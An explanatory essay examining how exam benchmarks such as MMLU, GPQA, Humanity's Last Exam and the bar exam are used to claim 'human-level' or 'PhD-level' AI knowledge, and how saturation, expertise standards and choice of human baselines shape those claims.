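# Human-level knowledge in AI: what it means and how well exam questions measure it

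## How did exam scores become the measure of what AI models know?

People who build, sell and study AI often say that a model has "human-level" or "expert-level" knowledge. They usually base this claim on an exam in which the model matched or beat the score of some group of people. The questions are like those that students and professionals face, in subjects from chemistry to law. Companies publish these results when they announce new models, and governments use them when they write rules for AI.

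A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of writing, adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which yields products such as ChatGPT. The model learns a good deal about the world during training, because predicting how "The capital of Australia is" continues requires some knowledge of geography. Nobody can read a complete list of what the finished network contains, so people have to ask it questions to find out.

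An exam benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and researchers use it as a standard way to compare models. A program scores each model's answers automatically, and the score is normally the percentage that are right.

Nobody can directly observe how much chemistry a person or a program knows. Specialists in testing call a quality like this a construct, meaning something they want to measure but cannot see. An exam score is a proxy, an observable number that stands in for the construct. If a model gets 80 of 100 chemistry questions right, we can infer that it knows chemistry, or knows it as well as a chemist does, only to the extent that the questions represent the subject and the model's way of answering them would work on other questions.

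### MMLU

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, set the pattern. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because they were dissatisfied with existing tests. GLUE, a collection of language exercises from 2018, had lasted about a year before the best models outscored people on it. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, lasted about another year. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the tests were missing something, rather than that models now understood language as well as people do. They also pointed out that models were by then training on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, and that existing tests covered little of the specialised material in them.

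Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The questions cover 57 subjects, a few of which appear at several levels, such as high school psychology and professional psychology. In one medical question, a man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must choose which of four vessels the surgeons damaged. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people contain.

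The scoring program gives the model a line of text naming the subject, then up to five solved examples, then a new question with four options, and ends with the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next thing to appear. The program takes the most probable letter as the model's answer and checks it against the key, so no one has to read or grade written answers. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade and had no standard measure.

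Random guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored about that, while the largest reached 43.9%. On the crude assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the largest version knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasized this unevenness. They had built the test to find a model's blind spots as well as to rank models, but company announcements later reported the single average.

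The exam format caught on for good reasons. Once the questions are written, testing another model costs little more than the computing time, whereas hiring specialists in 57 subjects to interview each new model would be slow and expensive. The same answer earns the same mark whoever built the model, and outsiders can rerun a public exam to check a company's figure. An exam can also cover more subjects than any single human examiner could. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) defends exams on much the same grounds, citing their objectivity, breadth and suitability for automatic scoring at scale. Medical licensing uses questions of this kind too. The realistic alternative in 2020, chatting with a model and forming an impression, was much worse.

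### Harder exams

Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be an "enduring and informative goalpost". It stayed useful only slightly longer than GLUE. Within about five years the leading models were scoring above 90%, and the test was saturated, meaning that the best models all scored too high for it to separate them.

Researchers responded by writing harder exams, such as MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), released in November 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. When the exam appeared, GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, the subset that companies usually report. The top score had risen to 87.7% by the time *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 benchmarks.

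The next, harder exam was Humanity's Last Exam, made by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says the exam was needed because good results on MMLU and GPQA were "no longer strong signals of progress". The exam first circulated in January 2025. A year later, *Nature* published the paper describing it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), credited to the two organisations and a consortium of question writers.

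Students compiled MMLU from existing questions, whereas nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote original questions for the new exam. The incentives were a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship of the paper. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. The rest require a short, exact answer, and a second language model checks whether the response matches the key, allowing for differences in form such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

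The organisers tested each submitted question on several of the leading models of the time and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed, or, for multiple choice, if on average they did worse than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then cut these in two rounds to a public set of 2,500 and a private set, which the organisers hold back to detect models that have merely adapted to the public one.

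The low scores at launch, 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.0% for its o1, are partly an artefact of the filter, as the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI themselves point out. They are therefore an imperfect measure of how far models stood from the frontier of human knowledge. An exam made only of questions that one chemist got wrong would produce a low score for that chemist too. The rise since launch is more informative than the starting level. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 25.3%. In the original preprint, Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year.

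By October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes rankings, had replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version from the same makers, half reasoning and half knowledge. The company's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations. Saturation may not explain this change as well as it explains the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis calls HLE-Diamond a "refined" version and does not say that the original had stopped separating models, and outside reviewers had by then disputed some of the original's answers. The best model in the October ranking scored 68% on the new version, which leaves room for higher scores. However, HLE-Diamond counts for only a tenth of the index, while coding and office tasks make up half.

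### How fast exams saturate

"Saturated" can be a loose word, and Akhtar and colleagues gave it a formula. They take the five best scores on a benchmark and subtract the fifth from the first. They divide that gap by the statistical error one would expect in it, given that any exam has a limited number of questions. Calling the result *R*, they define a saturation index as

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the leading models' scores differ by less than the noise, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five scores lay between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap was one point and the expected error 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the expected error 9.3, which gives an index of 0.22. Scores can also crowd together well below 100%. The leaders on LiveBench,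 a test that its makers update regularly, scored around 79%, yet the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation rather than a finished task.

With 0.7 as the threshold, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. That count depends on a choice in the formula. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the error from the square root of the number of questions, so an exam with 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. This widens the margin of error and raises the index. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from "very low" to "very high". The ranking is therefore more robust than the finding that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

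The study offers only indirect evidence of how quickly benchmarks saturate. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and it compares different tests at one moment instead of following each test over time. The rate for newer benchmarks is already high. If it is roughly right, a new benchmark has about a two-in-five chance of becoming unable to separate the leading models within two years. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Benchmarks with more questions were less prone to saturation.

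Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If an exam is a valid measure of some ability, many models scoring near the top may mean that they have mastered it, or that the exam was too small or too easy to show the differences that remain. The makers of successive exams have mostly concluded that the exam was inadequate, while the laboratories announcing the same scores have tended to treat them as evidence of mastery.

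### "PhD-level" models

In December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) described Google's Gemini Ultra as "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU", based on its score of 90.0%. A Google product page listed the "human expert" score as 89.8%, a figure that MMLU's makers had partly guessed. The same page listed 86.4% for GPT-4, with a note that the two models used different prompting methods.

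In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, higher than a group of PhD holders whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the same questions. It scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so physics raised the overall score considerably. OpenAI cautioned in the post that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at some of the problems that a PhD should be able to solve.

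Later claims were broader. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 was like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". Altman's comparison extended the 2024 one from a single benchmark in three sciences to every subject, and he based it on how the models felt to talk to. GPT-5 got about a quarter of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam right.

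Google went back to citing scores that November. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu cited Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam as evidence of "PhD-level reasoning". The low second score does not refute the claim, because Humanity's Last Exam covers so many subjects that no human specialist could answer most of it either. But it does show how vague "PhD-level" is. A doctorate certifies depth in one narrow field, and neither exam tests a model the way a doctoral examiner would.

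Saturation has since become a selling point. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the new model "saturates" the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, with a score of 98%.

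## What would it mean for a model to know as much as a human expert?

A claim that a model has "expert-level knowledge" is incomplete until the speaker says what counts as knowledge and which people the model has to match. An expert can recall facts, explain them, do the work of the field and judge other people's work in it, and written questions measure some of these abilities much better than others. The model could be compared with the general public, one specialist, or specialists in every subject at once. With the same set of scores, a model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

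### What an expert knows

Exams test recall of facts most directly. For example, a written question can test whether a chemist knows the boiling point of a compound. The main difficulty is that no exam is long enough to cover every fact an expert knows.

Experts also understand how facts fit together. One student might answer the MMLU question about the man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery by remembering the answer from a practice test. Another might work out that small glands next to the thyroid regulate calcium, that they need a blood supply, and that one of the four vessels provides it. Both would get the mark, so a single question cannot separate memory from understanding. An examiner could in principle tell them apart with a series of questions that change details of the case or ask for the reasoning, and researchers have run tests like this on models.

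Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, spent decades building expert systems, programs that solve specialist problems using knowledge that people have encoded by hand. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he listed the knowledge such a program needs about its field: terms, descriptions, basic data, models of how processes work, a large stock of remembered cases, analogies, and rules of thumb for "good guessing". Written questions could draw on nearly all of this, although rules of thumb would show up only in how someone tackles a problem.

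Practical skill is harder to reach. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something, and argued that knowing how is not just a matter of knowing facts. If people had to consider a rule before every intelligent act, they could never begin, because considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and so would require considering another rule first. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without first considering a rule.

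A written question can test a skill directly only if the skill produces writing. An examiner can ask a mathematician for a proof or a lawyer for a contract and grade the result, but a surgeon can only describe in writing how to stitch.

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. An examiner can still test this knowledge by showing them photographs and asking which one is the friend. This kind of test works whenever the judgement can be given as a short answer and there is a reliable answer key.

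Experts' knowledge of one another is also tacit, which makes it hard to write an answer key for questions that depend on it. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, since 1972. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joe Weber claimed to have found a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around the field and found that nobody else had read it. To an outsider it looked like a major discovery, but Weber had so little credibility left that his colleagues ignored it. An exam question could ask whether the paper deserved attention, but the answer depended on Weber's reputation at the time among a few hundred people, and little about that reputation was in print.

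A model that learns from text could easily miss this sort of judgement. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.1's answers to basic questions about gravitational waves with a specialist's and found that they agreed. A second model, which drew on ten fringe papers, gave wrong answers in equally professional prose. The questions covered well-established science, so ChatGPT's good result does not show that it could have spotted a paper like Weber's when it was new.

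### Talking like an expert

During those years among physicists, Collins learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics, but he could not do the calculations, help build the apparatus or contribute to papers. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language acquired by talking with its practitioners. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work.

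Collins tested this fluency twice. In the first test, a physicist asked Collins and a second physicist seven technical questions. Nine other physicists then read the answers without being told who had written them. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

The second test, in 2015, used eight new questions and more people. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, giving up to 32 points in total. Three of their fellow specialists averaged 27. Collins, who could not do the physics, got 25, well above the average of 19 for three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists. Two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17.

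These tests were small and the author was also the subject, but they are a warning about any exam that consists only of words. Collins and Evans go further and propose the strong interactional hypothesis, which says that a person with full interactional expertise is indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test involving language alone. They present this as a bold conjecture that may be wrong. If it is right, written questions can measure interactional expertise completely but cannot show whether the person answering could do the work. That matters for language models because they learn mainly from what practitioners have written.

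Collins would not credit a computer with even this much on the basis of its answers alone. In the 1990s, he argued that computers cannot be intelligent because they cannot take part in the life of a community. Less contact with a community can also leave knowledge out of date. Collins got one of the 2015 questions wrong because the physicists had changed their minds about a source of noise during the decade in which he saw less of them. A model without web access similarly misses changes that happen after its training data end.

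### Which people must it match?

Suppose a model takes an exam in five subjects and scores 95, 92, 90, 70 and 60. Each subject has its own specialists, who score 85 in it and 35 in each of the other four. The model averages 81.4 and any one specialist averages 45. Assume the average person scores no more than 35 in any subject, since even specialists get only that outside their own field. With these invented scores, the model beats the average person in every subject and has a higher average than any one specialist, but it scores below the specialists in two subjects. Whether it is "human-level" depends on which of these comparisons defines the term.

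| "Human-level" means | Standard | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beating an average person | At most 35 in each subject | Yes, in all five |
| Matching a specialist in one subject | 85 in that subject | Yes in three, no in two |
| Matching the specialist in every subject | 85 in all five | No |
| Beating any single person across all subjects | An average of 45 | Yes, by 36.4 points |
| Passing for an expert under questioning | The judgement of another expert | The scores do not settle it |

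Beating an average person is the weakest standard here, and a common one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that researchers call a benchmark result "superhuman" when it exceeds average human accuracy. That makes sense for everyday reasoning, which most adults do well, but means little in organic chemistry, which most adults have never studied. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a somewhat higher standard, comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.

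Beating any single person sounds far more impressive, but the standard gets easier as an exam gets broader. If an exam has *n* equally weighted subjects and specialists score as above, a specialist's average is

35 + 50/*n*

Suppose each specialist scores 85 in their own field and 35 in every other subject. Their average is 45 across five subjects and 35.9 across the 57 in MMLU. A model that scored 40 in all 57 would therefore have a higher average than every specialist, while trailing each of them by 45 points in their own field. Such breadth is valuable and no person has it, but it is not expertise.

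I think it makes sense to require specialist scores in every subject when testing claims such as Sam Altman's that GPT-5 was like an expert "in any topic", because that claim covers every subject. One objection is that no person could meet this standard either, so "human-level" seems the wrong name for it. But people don't take all their questions to one person. They ask a doctor about a rash and a lawyer about a lease, and someone deciding whether to ask a model instead needs to know how it compares with the doctor on rashes.

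An average can also hide a failure to match specialists in some subjects. The example model averages 81.4, while a panel of five specialists, each answering in their own field, averages 85. If the model scored 99 in its three best subjects and the same as before in the other two, its average would rise to 85.4. It would then beat the panel overall but still trail the specialists by 15 and 25 points in those two subjects.

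### The expert Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Feigenbaum proposed a version for experts, the Feigenbaum Test, which covers three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a judge who belongs to the US National Academies questions a fellow member and a computer without knowing which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as one might with a colleague. The computer passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human expert.

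An advantage of this test over a fixed exam is that the judge can ask follow-up questions. A model that has memorised an answer may do badly when the next question depends on it. Still, *Artificial Intelligence in Humans* (2013) objects that an impostor coached to respond like an expert might pass, much as students pass exams with memory and test-taking technique. Collins's experience suggests that this would take a lot of coaching. Collins needed years of conversation with physicists, and by the end understood a good deal of physics. The objection therefore weakens the test more as evidence of practical ability than as evidence of knowledge.

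The result also depends heavily on the judge. Two social scientists with no special knowledge of gravitational-wave physics marked the answers in Collins's second game and scored everyone about the same, giving the physicists 19 points, Collins 20 and the other social scientists 19.

Even specialists can have trouble telling a model's short written answers from a human expert's. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers saw Dennett's answer to a question alongside four from the model and had to pick out the real one without asking follow-up questions. Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were wrong about half the time even though the model got under half of the MMLU questions right.

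A test with fewer rounds is easier for a machine to pass. Suppose a judge can identify the computer 70% of the time. In ten rounds, the judge would need nine correct choices to rule out luck at the usual 5% level, and would fall short about 85% of the time. A result that the judge could not identify the computer may therefore just mean that the test had too few rounds.

Feigenbaum noticed that a machine much better than any expert would fail the test, because its answers would reveal that it was a machine. Today's models could fail in the same way by answering too fast or by knowing too much outside the field. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (2022) suggests a sensible fix. Expert judges still do not know whose answer they are reading, but they decide whether to accept it. The organisers then compare how often the judges accept answers from the machine and from the human expert,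 so being better than the expert helps the machine.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Researchers who define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most mental tasks, have had to choose among these standards. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). The performance scale is as follows.

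| Level | Performance on a task |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The comparison group is adults who have the skill in question. For writing English, that means people who are literate and fluent in the language. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged that the leading language models were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the scale with level 4 renamed "Exceptional".

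The rating depends heavily on who counts as skilled. In a comparison with practising cardiologists, an average cardiologist is only Competent, although patients would call that doctor an expert. In a comparison with everyone who has a medical degree, the same cardiologist probably ranks as Expert or higher. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of comparison group to whoever builds the test.

Converting an exam score into a percentile also requires knowing how much people's scores vary. In the five-subject example, suppose specialists' scores follow a bell curve centered on 85 with a standard deviation of 5. The model's scores of 95 and 92 are then at about the 98th and 92nd percentiles, which makes it Expert in those subjects, and its 90 is at about the 84th, which makes it Competent. If the standard deviation is 10 instead, the model is only Competent in all three subjects. Its scores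 of 70 and 60 are below the specialists' median in either case.

The scheme does not make clear whether three subjects out of five would make the model Competent overall. Morris and colleagues require a model to perform at a given level on "most" cognitive tasks. They expect the necessary share to be very high but below 100%, but they do not give a number or specify which tasks should count. Two people could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about the model's level.

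They would not consider an exam alone sufficient. They want tests to include tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score automatically, and they consider learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help essential to generality. But they do not require a system to think or understand as people do. The difference between memory and understanding matters to them only if it affects what a system can do.

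### The well-educated adult

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, also led *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which uses a different person as the standard. To count as AGI, a model must match the range and quality of one well-educated adult's mental abilities. The paper explicitly does not require the combined knowledge of all such adults. Models are scored from 0 to 100%, with general knowledge and nine other abilities worth 10 points each.

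The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and inferred a common ability behind each group. The theory arranges many narrow abilities, such as knowledge of general science, under fewer broad ones.

General knowledge has five parts, worth two points each. For common sense, a model must score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and above 80% on one about everyday morality. Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take after college-level courses, test science, social science and history. A model needs the top mark of 5, which often puts a student in about the top fifth of test-takers, and must pass checks that it has not simply memorised the answers.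 The last part, culture, covers current affairs, for which the model may search the web, and popular culture, including recognising faces and songs.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and GPT-5 at 9. The models' overall scores were 27% and 57%. Both were close to the maximum for general knowledge but scored zero on some other abilities, such as forming new long-term memories.

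A 9 out of 10 here is weaker evidence of expertise than it sounds. A model gets full marks for science if it passes any two of physics, chemistry and biology, and the same "any two" rule applies to the five subjects in social science and the four in history. It can therefore get all six points in these areas while failing six of the twelve subjects. The test also leaves out medicine, law and engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are testing for appreciable knowledge rather than knowledge of every subject. That is reasonable for their definition, since few well-educated adults know both chemistry and art history at this level, but the score cannot show that a model knows as much as a specialist.

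The general knowledge score also leaves out how often a model makes things up. The framework scores that separately, under memory retrieval, where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got 0 out of 4. Most people would hesitate to call someone knowledgeable if they often made up facts, even if they did well on an exam.

A deeper objection is that the theory describes people. Two years earlier, Morris and colleagues had warned that psychological tests need checking before they are used on computers, because they may not measure the same thing there as in people. A student with a 5 in biology has usually taken the course, done the laboratory work and learned much that the exam doesn't cover, which we can't assume of a model. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against memorised answers, for instance by recommending that testers rephrase questions, but rephrasing cannot show whether human abilities are the right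 categories for a machine.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the parts, because strength in one can make up for total failure in another. It uses a geometric mean instead, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. This lowers GPT-4's result for general knowledge from 80 to 6.3 out of 100, because it had full marks in four parts and zero in culture. That seems too harsh. A true geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so the 6.3 must come from replacing the zero with a tiny number, and a different tiny number would give a different result. The zero also may not reflect ignorance, since the culture questions involve web search, pictures and music, and Hendrycks and colleagues credited GPT-4 with no ability to see or hear.

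For less extreme profiles, the choice of average hardly matters. The geometric mean of the five-subject model's scores is 80.1, and the ordinary average is 81.4. The "any two" rule matters far more. If the five subjects were the five in social science and the pass mark were 85, the model would get full marks. A model that scored 85 in two subjects and zero in the other three would also get full marks.

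## Which humans set the standard of comparison?

To find out whether a model matches people, researchers have to give people the same test. The score of a stated group of people, used as the standard for the model, is called a human baseline. Some of the human figures that companies quote were carefully measured, while others are partly guesswork. One of the best-known exams has no human score.

### MMLU's two human scores

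MMLU has two figures for human accuracy, 55 points apart. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the lower one, 34.5%, by testing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had no special training in the subjects. Assuming they guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, they knew about one answer in eight. GPT-3 scored more than nine points higher. By this standard, AI was already better than people at MMLU when the test came out, even though GPT-3 scored barely above chance in college chemistry.

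The higher figure, 89.8%, is an estimate of what experts would score, and no expert took the test to produce it. Many of MMLU's questions came from practice material for real exams, so Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile on those exams. On the US medical licensing exams, that was around 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess".

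The kind of person who counts as an expert varies by subject. In medicine, it is someone near the top of the class, since most people who become doctors score below the 95th percentile. In high school psychology, it is a high-scoring teenager. The 89.8% figure also combines the top candidates' scores from separate exams, so it is closer to the score of a large panel than to that of any one person.

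The estimate was good enough to show roughly how far GPT-3 had to go. But Google's claim that Gemini Ultra had outperformed human experts rested on a lead of 0.2 points, which is far too small when the estimate relies partly on guesses. For example, if the expert scores for half the test were guesses, raising them by an average of 0.4 points would erase the lead.

### GPQA's experts and outsiders

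David Rein and colleagues, who introduced GPQA in 2023, tested two groups of people on its questions. The first were experts in the question's field, such as chemists answering chemistry questions. The second were highly skilled people from outside the field, who could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a question. According to LabIndex, a site that catalogues benchmarks, the experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%.

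This design tests the questions as well as the people. If clever outsiders with a search engine had matched the specialists, the questions would not have required expertise. The outsiders scored only nine points above guessing, which is good evidence that the questions did require it.

Looking back at their wrong answers, the experts recognised some as clear mistakes, and discounting these raises their score from 65% to 74%. The 74% figure is probably closer to what they knew, because an expert who misreads a question still knows the subject. But 65% is the fairer comparison with a model's raw score, because a model's careless errors count against it.

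Neither number is a score on the 198-question GPQA Diamond, although people often quote both as Diamond scores. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, for instance, gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond. LabIndex lists 65% for GPQA as a whole and 81.3% for the experts on Diamond. Diamond was meant to be the hardest subset, but Rein and colleagues also chose its questions for quality, and a question was more likely to look good if the experts had answered it correctly. Choosing questions this way raises the same experts' score on those that remain.

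The PhD holders OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress, a website that collects news of advances in science and living standards. At 77.3%, o1 scored higher than OpenAI's experts but four points lower than the original experts.

One advantage of OpenAI's group as a baseline is that its members' answers played no part in choosing the questions. But OpenAI's claim about o1 was true of one group of PhD holders, and the company did not say in its announcement how many it recruited, how long they had, or whether each answered only questions in their own field. The last point could matter a lot, because a chemist answering physics questions would lower the human average.

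The choice between these baselines no longer affects whether newer models outscore humans. According to LabIndex, the best models scored 93 to 94% on Diamond by June 2026, well above every human figure for GPQA.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with people who had taken the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The exam takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. The pass mark varies by state, from 260 to 273.

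The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4 a score of 298, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 a score of 213, around the 10th. It cited results like these as evidence of "human-level performance on the majority of these professional and academic exams".

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the bar exam test, published their own account a year later. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024) reported a total of 297 and emphasised that this was enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. Their institutions were less careful with GPT-4's 75%, which was its score on the multiple-choice half only. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* said that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam" and that this put it in the 90th percentile, while Bucerius Law School said the same 75% put it in the top 15%.

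The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so the 90th-percentile figure had to come from elsewhere. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, found a likely source in charts from Illinois, which used to publish percentiles for its own, similar exam. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. Two years later, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-timers.

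Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeaters | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and points are the same in every row, but its rank ranges from the top tenth to slightly below the middle, depending on which people it is compared with.

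The last step shows how this works. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and inferred the spread from pass rates in New York. A standard deviation of about 34 points gives the same 62nd percentile for GPT-4. On that curve, about 30 of every 100 first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, including all 30 who fail. Take those 30 away and it beats 32 of the remaining 70:

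(62 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 46%

This is close to the 45th percentile in the table. Martínez sometimes gives the figure as the 48th, but the arithmetic supports the lower number.

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring a comparison with first-time candidates, or with those who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. That seems right, since people who fail the exam can't practise law. But even the people who pass are mostly recent graduates, and they have little reason to aim for more than a pass. A rank among them is therefore weaker evidence of legal ability than it would be if every extra point helped them.

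GPT-4's essay scores are less reliable than its multiple-choice scores. Two members of the team, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the essays together and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 6. They compared the essays with sample answers that state examiners had published as good but not necessarily perfect. They also showed some of the essays to colleagues, whose marks were as high or higher. Martínez objected that the two had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and knew from the start that they were marking a machine's work. Small marking errors would matter, because a written score nine points lower out of 200 would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time test-takers on that half of the exam.

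Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6%, almost the same as the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found. Martínez also accepted that GPT-4 had very probably passed, because its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark and only very large errors in the essay marks could change that. But the dispute largely discredits the 90th percentile as a comparison with ordinary candidates. The replacement figures are also estimates, which depend on the assumed bell curve and the disputed essay marks.

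### Online workers as "humans"

Before MMLU, researchers often claimed "superhuman" results on tests of natural language understanding (NLU). In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores for these tests came from. Their main example was SuperGLUE, on which the best systems outscored people in six of ten tasks.

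In most comparisons, the systems answered the whole test while people answered only a sample of it, often 100 questions. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, 100 questions made up 3% of the test. A sample this small leaves the human score uncertain by several points, enough to reverse some of the closer results.

Researchers also scored people's answers differently from task to task. For one task, they averaged the scores of individual workers. For most of the others, they scored the majority answer of a group, usually of five. Suppose each of five people gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are independent. At least three of them will be right 94% of the time, so the human baseline would be 80% with averaging and 94% with voting. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the actual gain from voting smaller, but a system that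 beats one person may still lose to five people voting.

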